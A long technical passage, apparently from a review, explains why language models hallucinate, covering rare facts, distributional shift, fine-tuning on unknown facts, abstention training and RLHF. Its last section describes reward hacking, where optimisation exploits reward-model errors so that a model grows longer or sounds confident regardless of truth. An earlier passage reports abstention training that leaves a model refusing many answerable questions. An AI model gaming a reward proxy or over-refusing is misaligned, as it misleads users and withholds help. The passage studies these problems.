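The premise that facts have *no pattern* is the most restrictive. It fits birthdays well, but a model can often guess someone's nationality from their name, and will then be wrong less often than the bound implies. A model could also use the rules of arithmetic to tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison. The singleton bound is also useless for yes-or-no questions, because each has only one wrong answer, which makes the second term alone 2.

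Invented references have been among the most notorious hallucinations, yet few titles should be singletons, since authors and publishers advertise their work and most titles appear in several places. The bound is only a minimum, so it is consistent with these errors but doesn't explain them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that they occur because the network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text would.

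A larger corpus repeats some facts that were singletons in a smaller one, but it also adds new singletons. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) models text as heavy-tailed, with a few very common items and many rare ones. In such data, some items appear only once however large the corpus is. Their share falls as the corpus grows, and the paper's analysis suggests that it falls more slowly for encyclopedia articles and stories than for programming problems.

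### Tests on rare facts

Experiments had shown the link between rarity and error before anyone proved it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and over 55 per cent when there were around 10,000.

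Human annotators, who had the relevant text in front of them, did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about obscure subjects are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many documents, so those documents very probably explain its earlier accuracy. The document count is a crude measure, though, because in a manual check only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question.

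Researchers extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that a model might need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. They considered it more promising to let models retrieve documents, which made the models less dependent on what they had seen in training. The extrapolation varied only model size, however, and Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 79 per cent on hard questions from memory, which suggests that better training can provide much of the improvement.

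Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the singleton bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton share rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent. This is consistent with the theorem, even though the rate was below the singleton share, because miscalibration also rose. Small T5 and GPT-2 language models, fine-tuned on invented biographies, also hallucinated less when there were fewer singletons. However, a corpus of fixed size with fewer singletons has room for fewer distinct facts, so these models also had less to learn.

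Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating some training examples. When they repeated 5 per cent of the biographies ten times near the end of training, the smallest T5 model's hallucination rate fell by about 40 per cent. The same late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and only early repetition reduced their rate, by 8 to 10 per cent. These rates come from text that the models generated freely. When the T5 model was asked for particular facts, its accuracy stayed at about the level it had reached before the repetition, while a model trained without the repetition kept improving. The T5 model probably hallucinated less because it kept to the biographies it had learned best, which would not help a user who asks about someone else.

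The newest test concerns facts that follow a pattern. Chemistry makes some formulas more likely than others, so a model can sometimes get a formula right without having seen it in training. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose a chemical formula for a material with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once.

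Uzunoglu and colleagues compared hallucinations with correct new formulas in gpt-oss-20b. On unseen materials from the same version of the database, more singletons led to more false formulas and more correct new ones. On materials added to the database later, nearly all of the model's output was new whatever the singleton share, and more singletons led to fewer false formulas. With 16 attempts per material, its success rate rose from 21.3 per cent with no singletons to 27.8 per cent with only singletons. The researchers accepted only the recorded formula, so they may have counted some workable alternatives as false. Still, the experiment suggests that a high singleton share is a warning sign mainly where facts are unrelated, because varied examples can help a model learn a pattern where one exists.

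### Is hallucination inevitable?

The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* said the preprint showed that language models will always hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects that conclusion, arguing that models can abstain when uncertain. OpenAI is right about what the theorem implies, because a program that looks up answers in a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

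The theorem allows for such a program through δ. Suppose the training distribution always gives the teacher's true birthday, and a model always says "I don't know". The model gives this reply a probability of 1 where the training distribution gives it 0, so δ is 1 and the theorem's lower bound on the error rate falls below zero. The model never errs, but it predicts the training text very poorly. The bound therefore applies to models that imitate their training text closely, as base models do, and later training can move a model away from imitation. Vempala (2025), in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, said that such training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. He and his co-authors blame the persistence of hallucination partly on benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

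A useful system must also recognise when it lacks an answer, and the theorem does not guarantee that it can. But the evidence from current models is encouraging. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon declines nearly all the AA-Omniscience questions that it can't answer correctly.

The theory of computation provides a separate argument that hallucination is inevitable. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a computable function that gives the true answers. They prove that no language model can learn every such function, so a model used as a general problem solver must sometimes be wrong. On this definition, "I don't know" would presumably be a hallucination whenever the function has an answer. The proof doesn't show that errors are frequent. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*,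 Suzuki, He and Tian (2025) accept that some errors must remain over infinitely many possible inputs, but prove that enough good training data can make their probability negligible. The two results are compatible, but the second is more relevant to deciding whether to rely on a model.

Avoiding falsehoods may still require a model to say less. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study a game in which an algorithm sees more and more strings from an unknown language, knowing only that the language is on a list of candidates. They prove that for any countable list, an algorithm can eventually produce only new, valid strings, meaning unseen strings that belong to the language. But their method may draw these from an ever narrower part of the language, and they leave open whether this loss of breadth is necessary.

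Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for most collections of languages, a large class of generators, including those that predict the next token, cannot come to cover every unseen valid string without also producing invalid ones, even as the training data grow. The result concerns complete coverage in the limit, so developers can't use it to calculate how much breadth a real model must give up to reach a given error rate. The conflict between breadth and validity disappears for any countable collection if the generator is also trained on examples labelled as invalid. Pretraining text doesn't normally include such labels, but people can provide them by marking a model's answers as wrong.

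## Prompts and training examples unlike what the model has learned

Distributional shift occurs when the inputs a model receives in use, or in a later stage of training, come from a different source than those it learned from. The singleton bound assumes that people's questions come from the same source as the training data. A retired teacher's birthday is a rare fact within that source, but asking for it involves no shift.

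Write *x* for an input and *y* for its correct answer, with Pₜ for their distribution in training and Pᵤ for their distribution in use. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of machine learning in general, define two kinds of shift:

- covariate shift, where Pₜ(*x*) ≠ Pᵤ(*x*) but Pₜ(*y* | *x*) = Pᵤ(*y* | *x*), so the inputs change and the correct answer to any given input doesn't
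- semantic shift, where Pₜ(*y* | *x*) ≠ Pᵤ(*y* | *x*), so the correct answer to the same input changes

An example of the first kind is an image classifier that was trained on photographs of dogs on grass and is then given one of a dog in a raincoat. In language models, shift can lead to hallucination in four ways.

Unfamiliar prompts are a covariate shift. If someone asks a model who makes volor pri octacap, an invented medicine, the familiar form of the question makes company names likely answers, but the unfamiliar medicine name gives the model no basis for choosing among them.

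*Facts that change after training* are a semantic shift. Suppose a firm replaces its chief executive a month after a developer finishes collecting training data. The question "Who runs the firm?" is worded as before, so nothing in it lowers the probability of the old name, and the model may give that name very confidently.

*Fine-tuning examples outside the model's knowledge* create a shift between pretraining and fine-tuning. The example answers in SFT are written by people or other models and often contain facts that the base model never learned. Training still makes the model more likely to produce these answers. It may memorise the new facts, but it may also become more likely to produce details it has no basis for, or less able to recall facts it had already learned.

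*A model's own mistakes* cause the fourth kind of shift. In pretraining, the network predicts each token from text other people wrote. When it generates text, it predicts from its own earlier output, and once that output contains an error, the text so far may be unlike anything in the training corpus.

### A familiar riddle with one word changed

The answer to the old riddle about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of bricks weighs more is that they weigh the same. If the riddle is changed to two pounds of feathers and a pound of bricks, the feathers weigh more. The changed riddle is a rare prompt that closely resembles a very common one, and a model that answers "they weigh the same" has hallucinated, because its answer contradicts the weights given in the prompt.

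Some invented numbers show how this could happen to a model that can compare two pounds with one. Suppose that, in training text of this general shape, "the same" is the right answer 200 times as often as "the feathers". The word "two" is evidence for the altered version, and the model has to combine the two:

odds of "the same" = (odds from training) × (odds from the wording)

If the model treats the word "two" as 50 times more likely in the altered riddle than in the original, the odds are 200 × 1/50, or 4 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. If it treats the word as 1,000 times more likely, the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the right answer. So the model errs when it gives the changed word too little weight, even if it has learned everything it needs.

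Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, develop a formal version of this idea. In their example, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, presumably because short distances and walking go together in ordinary text, although the car has to be there to be washed. Their theorem states that the shortcut answer beats the correct one if it was sufficiently more common in training. The conclusion follows almost automatically from the theorem's assumption that the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two answers, which in this example would mean ignoring that the destination is a car wash. They also give a looser version, in which the prompt can count as evidence up to some limit.

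Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, except for one added fact that ruled one of them out. They asked models to choose between the two names without looking anything up, and asked about the deciding facts in separate questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to think briefly, chose the wrong name 23.9 per cent of the time, and in 61 per cent of those cases it had answered both separate questions correctly. Across eight combinations of model and setting, the share of wrong choices where the model had answered both questions correctly ranged from 36 to 80 per cent. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, every combination chose wrongly on at most 3.4 per cent of questions. In many of the errors, therefore, the model failed to use a fact that it could state when asked directly.

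More reasoning often helped. It reduced Claude's error rate to 6.2 per cent and DeepSeek V3.2's from 37.2 to 10.6 per cent, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 2.5 to 3.2 per cent. Gemini's rates may be low partly because it helped write the questions. On 500 everyday choices like the car wash, error rates ranged from 3.6 per cent for Gemini to 36.4 per cent for DeepSeek without reasoning. A wrong choice is bad advice but not necessarily a false statement, so these rates don't exactly measure hallucination. Newer versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini have since replaced the ones tested.

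The evidence that frequency in training causes these errors is weaker. Every model erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what we would expect if models simply favoured names they had seen often. GPT-5.2 with more thinking, for example, was wrong 8.2 per cent of the time in those cases and 13.5 per cent otherwise. Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors come from associations between a particular person and a particular prize, post or field. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often such associations occur in the models' training data.

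### Prompts from later months and other users

Trick questions show that a shift can produce errors, but most people don't ask trick questions. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided the prompts by date, location, and user group (how early someone began using the service and how much they used it). They then fine-tuned three base models on each of 27 training sets, which gave 81 models trained on 4.68 million prompts in total.

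Each model answered prompts from a different month, place or group than the prompts it was trained on. GPT-4o judged whether the model's answers were better than those of an "oracle" model trained on prompts from the same source as the test. To measure the shift, the researchers used MAUVE, which scores two collections of text near 1 if they are alike and near 0 if they are not. Random samples of the prompts scored 0.96 against each other.

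| What differed between training and test | Similarity (MAUVE) | Comparisons lost to the oracle | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The average loss rate of 73 per cent is the share of comparisons lost, not how far quality fell, and a model can lose most comparisons by a small margin. More importantly, the experiment did not measure falsehood. An answer can lose because it has the wrong format or length, and a judge can prefer the more polished of two false answers. The study is good evidence that shift affects general performance, but it does not estimate how many hallucinations shift causes.

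The losses between user groups were large even though their prompts were more alike than prompts from different months. This may be partly because the oracle in the comparisons over time trained on all the months up to the test, including those its competitor had trained on, whereas in the other comparisons the two training sets came from separate groups or places. Repeated prompts may be another reason. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often send the same template repeatedly, so an oracle for those users may have been trained on almost the same task it was tested on. Within the comparisons over time, though, both the shift and the losses grew as the gap between training and test lengthened.

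### Fine-tuning on facts the model never learned

The fine-tuning experiments count false answers directly. In the best known, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first had to find out what a base model already knew. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S with 10 different sets of four worked examples. For each set they recorded the model's likeliest answer and 16 random samples, and then sorted the questions into four categories:

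- *highly known* (24 per cent of questions), where the likeliest answer was always right
- *maybe known* (23 per cent), where it was sometimes right
- *weakly known* (17 per cent), where it was never right but a random sample sometimes was
- *unknown* (36 per cent), where no answer was ever right

The model always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind, for example, but never placed Benedict in Hubbard County.

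Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model could not decline to answer, so every error was a false statement. It learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped at peak accuracy on a separate set of questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it was clearly less accurate than a model trained on the same data without them.

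They summarised the pattern with a regression, in which *k* is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned so far, and *u* is the same for unknown examples:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Each unknown example the model learned therefore lowered accuracy by about as much as each known one raised it. On questions about other relations, such as who founded something when the training examples were about where something was, the coefficients were smaller (3.2 and −3.0) but had the same signs.

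The clearest result comes from a model trained only on unknown facts. Between its best point and the end of training, its accuracy on highly known questions fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent, so it gave false answers to many questions that the base model had always answered correctly. Training only on highly known facts gave a lower overall accuracy (40.5 per cent) than training on maybe-known facts (43.6 per cent). Maybe-known facts seem to teach a model to retrieve facts it has learned less firmly.

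These results came from one model, and few developers would make 50 passes through their data. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the smallest model, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training set contained only known facts. On Alpaca, a realistic training set of ordinary instructions and responses, accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak. But fine-tuning had first raised accuracy by teaching the model to answer questions, so accuracy ended only 2.6 points below the base model's.

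Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found much larger effects after only three passes. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university, and taught a Qwen 2.5 model the details of 2,000 of them before fine-tuning. When every fine-tuning example about one attribute, such as the degree subject, concerned unfamiliar people, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people it had learned about. The drop was much smaller when some of the examples about that attribute concerned familiar people. But removing the familiar examples also removed useful practice, so the unfamiliar ones may not have caused the whole drop.

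### Guessing or interference

Researchers differ on why learning where Benedict is can make a model forget who founded Science of Mind. Because the errors spread to unrelated kinds of question, Gekhman and colleagues suspect that the model learns a general habit of giving answers with no basis in what it already knows. Kaplan and colleagues argue instead that the new facts interfere with similar old ones.

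To test this, they taught models the countries of invented places. Some places had names like "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models learned both sets completely. After a million facts about places with city-like names, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points, whereas facts about coded places never cost more than 4 points. With 10,000 facts, names that were partly city-like and partly code fell in between:

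| Invented names | Similarity to real cities inside the base model | Loss of accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two parts replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one part replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully city-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory predicts this order. Suppose the network represents each place name as a list of numbers, called its key, and stores facts by linking keys to answers. When training teaches it that Bergadena is in Greece, the score for "Greece" in answer to a question about Milan changes by

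(learning rate) × (push towards "Greece") × (overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan)

where the overlap is the inner product of the two keys. A single new fact changes the score very little, but thousands of them can add up until a wrong country overtakes Italy.

The experiment is strong evidence against the network simply running out of capacity, because a million coded places would have used up that capacity too. It doesn't quite rule out learned guessing. A model could learn to guess only when a name looks like a city, and that habit would also affect answers about Milan more than training on coded places would.

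Wording matters much as names do. Dang and colleagues trained models on a task that used unknown facts, then tested them on variants. Accuracy fell by 16.6 per cent on variants with similar wording and a different meaning, but by only 6.7 per cent on variants with the same meaning and different wording. As the models learned unknown facts, their attention mechanism, which draws on earlier tokens, gave less weight to the person's name in the question. The models then depended more on the surrounding words, which many questions share.

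Fine-tuning also probably does not erase the old facts. When Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and finished with known ones, which made up a fifth of the data, its accuracy nearly matched that of a model trained only on known facts. Training on the same examples in shuffled order worked less well. The recovery extended to attributes that the final examples did not cover, which would be hard to explain if the network had lost those facts. Fine-tuning seems more likely to have disrupted the model's ability to retrieve them.

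Developers can avoid much of the damage. Kaplan and colleagues cut the loss from 15 points to about 2 by penalising the model for moving away from the probabilities it gave early in fine-tuning. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. Developers can also leave facts the model doesn't know out of the fine-tuning data. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta did this for Llama 3 by keeping its fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

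### What fine-tuning teaches a model to say when it doesn't know

Forgetting explains new errors on facts the base model had learned. For questions it could never have answered, what matters is how developers labelled the unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the training loss. If the network can't link an unfamiliar question to its answer, it can still reduce its loss by predicting the kind of answer that such questions usually have. The best prediction of this sort is a single distribution for all of them:

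P_blind(*y*) = the distribution that minimises the total loss over all unfamiliar examples

In SFT, the best blind guess on unfamiliar training examples is the mixture of labels on those examples, for the same reason that a base model's best prediction matches the proportions in its corpus. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this guess whenever a question was unfamiliar.

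They tested the prediction on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct options were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the correct options for the familiar questions were still spread evenly, but those for the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread, and the second's approached half B and half C.

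They then used trivia questions to test whether the same effect could teach a model to abstain. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more false answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model, trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, increasingly gave that reply instead. A third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but for randomly chosen questions, and it abstained at about the same rate whether or not a question was familiar. So the number of "I don't know" answers in the training data matters less than which questions they are paired with. The ideal memoriser in the previous section lacked this link between abstaining and not knowing.

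Gekhman and colleagues also tried this relabelling, on a training set that was half known and half unknown. Without it, the model at its best point answered 43 of every 100 test questions correctly and 57 incorrectly. With it, the model answered about 36 correctly and 22 incorrectly, and abstained on the other 41. When training continued, the original model became less accurate on the questions it answered, but the model trained with relabelling did not.

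In real fine-tuning data, one response can mix facts that the base model can recall with facts that it can't. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split 3,468 responses written by volunteers into claims and tested whether the base model, Qwen3-4B, could recall each claim when asked in several ways. It could recall about 79 per cent of the claims that depended on factual knowledge. They then trained three models on the same prompts, varying only which factual claims the responses kept, and asked the models for biographies of 500 people. The last column is calculated from their published percentages.

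| Claims kept that the base model knew | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 2,500 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 6,500 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 5,700 |

Training only on known claims removed more than half of the unsupported ones, though the model also refused 43 per cent of the requests. All three training sets contained the same 302 refusals, so their number cannot explain the difference. Kang's blind guess might. When the other responses contained only known claims, refusals were nearly the only response the model had seen to unfamiliar requests. Once unknown claims were present, most of the unfamiliar examples had detailed answers, and the model learned to give detailed answers too. This would also explain why half unknown was as harmful as all unknown, which Gekhman and colleagues' straight line does not predict. (The responses in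 the last row were also somewhat shorter, because unknown claims were scarcer.)

Models trained to abstain often abstain too much. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which models answer using retrieved documents, tested a 7-billion-parameter model before and after such training. The model's rate of correct abstention rose from 57.0 to 89.7 per cent, but afterwards it attempted only 42.7 per cent of the questions that had an answer, and it was no more accurate on those it attempted. The training made the model more cautious but no better at telling which questions it could answer.

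Other evidence suggests that models already have part of this ability. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that training two Qwen3 models for ten steps on a single problem with a missing premise made them better at judging when to abstain across seven benchmarks, and that this helped more than training on a thousand examples. Tests of the models' internal activity showed that they detected missing premises equally well before and after the training. The training changed how often their reasoning overrode this detection and produced an answer anyway. However, a model can find a missing premise in the prompt, and it may be harder to detect that a fact is missing from its own memory.

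### Continuing from a mistake

Research on translation systems gave the fourth kind of shift its name, *exposure bias*, because these systems are exposed only to correct text in training. When translating, they predict each word from the words they have already produced, so an early mistake can lead to a fluent sentence that has little to do with the source. In 2020 Chaojun Wang and Rico Sennrich found that training translation systems on their own outputs reduced hallucination. They also found that exposure bias did more harm on texts from an unfamiliar domain, so these two kinds of shift can make each other worse.

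A related problem in chatbots is *snowballing*, in which an early error leads the model to make further false claims. In 2023 Muru Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is a prime number. Its first word was "no", given before any calculation, and it then supported this wrong answer with the false claim that 13 × 745 = 9,677. When they showed it the claim separately, GPT-4 identified it as false, as it did with 87 per cent of its mistakes in their tests.

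Unlike a translation system, a chatbot can correct itself if it has room to. Models that reason before replying can work out a number's factors first and abandon a wrong step. Snowballing is therefore probably less important in current reasoning models than in the models of 2023, at least in mathematics, where a model can check its work. Further reasoning is less likely to reveal a wrong birth date, because the model may have no other fact to check it against.

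### Whether "out of distribution" explains anything

A sceptic could object that distributional shift cannot be tested as an explanation for errors, because nearly every prompt is new in its exact wording but also resembles something on the web. If a model answers a strange question correctly, one can say that its training covered the question, and if it fails, that the question was out of distribution. Tamang and colleagues note that there is no settled practice for detecting shift in complex real-world data, and Seegmiller and Preum point out that earlier tests of language models generally assumed a shift without measuring it.

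The fine-tuning experiments define unfamiliarity by the base model's own errors, which seems circular. Kang and colleagues, for example, score a trivia question by how many of 12 sampled answers are wrong. These scores can't show that the model errs on the questions because they are unfamiliar, but Kang and colleagues' conclusion is about which response the model gives, and they established it by changing the labels. Gekhman and colleagues' result isn't circular either, because they used the base model's errors on one set of questions to predict a later model's errors on another. Dang and colleagues avoid the problem altogether, since they invented the people and decided which ones the model would learn about.

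The objection has more force against explanations of errors in ordinary use. To answer it, researchers need a measure of shift that doesn't depend on the model's answers, and they need to choose it before they see the errors. MAUVE meets both conditions, but it compares whole collections of text, so it can't classify a single prompt. It also failed to predict that models would lose more often between user groups than between months. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, applies to single prompts, but it barely distinguished the shifted prompts in Seegmiller and Preum's study from random ones.

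Researchers could measure shift better by using the training corpus. For each question, they could count the documents that contain the relevant fact, as Kandpal and colleagues did, and also measure how closely the nearest passages match the question in wording and meaning. If questions about equally common facts produced more false answers when they were further from the corpus, shift would explain errors that rarity does not. For the altered riddle, researchers could count how often each version appears and test whether the ratio predicts the error rate across many riddles. They can run such tests on open models such as OLMo, whose training data are public, but only the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini have the data to test those models.

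## Optimising too hard for human approval

Distributional shift affects reward models too. A reward model learns from people's comparisons of responses written by one version of a language model, then scores responses from later versions as training changes the language model. Over-optimising against the reward model could make false answers more frequent. It could also make the language model's existing errors sound more confident and plausible, so that more of them count as hallucinations.

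### The training objective

The standard form of RLHF comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A reward model then learned to give each response a score *r* such that

P(people prefer *A* to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)))

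If a reward model scores one response 1 point higher than another, contractors should prefer it about 73 per cent of the time. Truth affects the score only to the extent that contractors noticed and rewarded it. Reward models correctly predicted 69.6 per cent of the preferences of contractors whose rankings were not in the training data.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the SFT model to maximise

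average of [*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π_SFT(*y* | *x*))] + γ × average of [log π(*z*)]

- *x* is a prompt, *y* is the response that the model writes in training, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is its score.
- π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model now gives the response, and π_SFT(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the SFT model gave it. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point.
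- β sets the penalty for moving. Ouyang and colleagues included it to limit over-optimisation.
- *z* is a passage of pretraining text, and γ controls how strongly training preserves the ability to predict such text. They added this term because reinforcement learning had lowered scores on some public benchmarks. In the simplest version, γ is zero.

When γ is zero, the ideal solution has a simple form:

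π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_SFT(*y* | *x*) × e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

Suppose someone asks for the retired teacher's birthday, and the SFT model is equally likely to say "I don't know" or to give a false date. A reward model that can't check the date might score the false answer 1 point higher. If β is 0.5, the ideal solution gives the false date about 7 times as often as it says "I don't know". Weakening the penalty by lowering β to 0.1 raises that ratio to about 22,000 to 1.

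### How training finds the reward model's mistakes

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* responses and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an unrelated random error. The winner will tend to be better than average, but its score will also tend to contain a positive error. If quality and error are both normally distributed,

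expected gain in quality = (gain in score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

When the random error in the scores has the same variance as true quality, a response that scores 2 points above the mean is, on average, only 1 point better than the mean. High scores therefore overstate quality, but choosing a higher-scoring response still improves quality on average. This random error can't explain why quality would eventually fall.

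A decline can happen when the errors grow as responses become less familiar. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of length:

1. Among the responses that people compared, longer ones were better, so the reward model learned to score length highly.
2. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable, so the language model's responses get longer.
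3. They become longer than nearly all the responses in the comparisons. Extra length no longer improves them, but the reward model still scores it highly.
4. Further training adds more length, even at the expense of quality.

Confidence could work the same way. If confident answers in the comparisons were more often right, a reward model could learn to score confidence highly. The language model could then learn to sound confident about everything.

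Collecting more comparisons of the same kind may not solve over-optimisation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the problem as a distributional shift and argues that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data. The reward model is trained on comparisons of the SFT model's responses, but it needs to be accurate about the responses the language model writes later in training.

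### The over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the decline by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which smaller reward models learned to imitate it. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the large one, whose score they treated as the true reward. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting model's reward set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

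- best-of-*n* sampling: true reward = *d*(*a* − *bd*)
- reinforcement learning: true reward = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The coefficient *a* describes the initial gain and *b* the later loss, and their values differ between the two methods. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1 in the first formula, true reward is *d* − 0.1*d*². It peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5 and returns to zero when *d* = 10, which wipes out the gain from optimisation. The smaller reward model's score would keep rising throughout.

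These values are only an illustration. The divergence for best-of-*n* sampling is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so reaching *d* = 5 would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. The largest experiment used 60,000, or a *d* of about 3.2. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, so this experiment tested the formula's prediction for larger samples.

In the formula for reinforcement learning, reward peaks where log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, reward peaks at a *d* of about 4.5 and returns to zero at about 12.2, so it falls more gradually than it rises.

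Larger reward models had a smaller *b*. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The KL penalty made training settle at a smaller *d* but did not raise the true reward at any given *d*, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The experiment's "true" reward was another model's score, not factual accuracy. If that model also overrated confident falsehoods, its score could rise while answers became less accurate. The experiment also left out any mismatch between what people choose and what they want. The curves are therefore good evidence that optimising against a proxy can go too far, but they don't show that hallucinations increase when it does.

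Later work has the same limitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far developers can optimise with a given number of comparisons. For *M* comparisons and a permitted divergence of *K*, they derived that

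achievable gain ∝ √min(log *M*, *K*), roughly

A set of *M* comparisons covers at most 2*M* responses, and the best of 2*M* random draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by only about √(2 log 2*M*) standard deviations. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log *M*, raising the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would increase it by only 40 per cent. Multiplying the data therefore lets developers safely move a model only a little further.

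Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula fitted very well when the labels were noise-free. It fitted slightly less well with noisy labels, which are more like human ones. In that case, a formula based on log *M* fitted marginally better for the smallest proxy.

### Lost calibration

Calibration gives more direct evidence about hallucination. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that post-training made GPT-4 less calibrated on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. The base and final models did equally well on average on the report's multiple-choice exams, so GPT-4 became less calibrated without becoming generally less accurate.

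The ideal solution above shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model chooses between two answers and gives the likelier one a probability of 60 per cent, which is also how often that answer is right. If the reward model scores the likelier answer 1 point higher and β is 0.5, its probability rises to 92 per cent. That answer is still right only 60 per cent of the time, so the model is now badly calibrated. However, sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities now gives a right answer 58 per cent of the time, up from 52 per cent. Losing calibration therefore doesn't necessarily produce more false answers, but it does make the probabilities less useful for deciding when to hedge or abstain.

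Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of GPT-4's loss of calibration either, because the model's post-training included other steps. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) examined the stages separately in other models. Instruction tuning, a form of SFT, significantly damaged calibration. Three passes of RLHF then did no significant further harm, and calibration did not get worse from one pass to the next.

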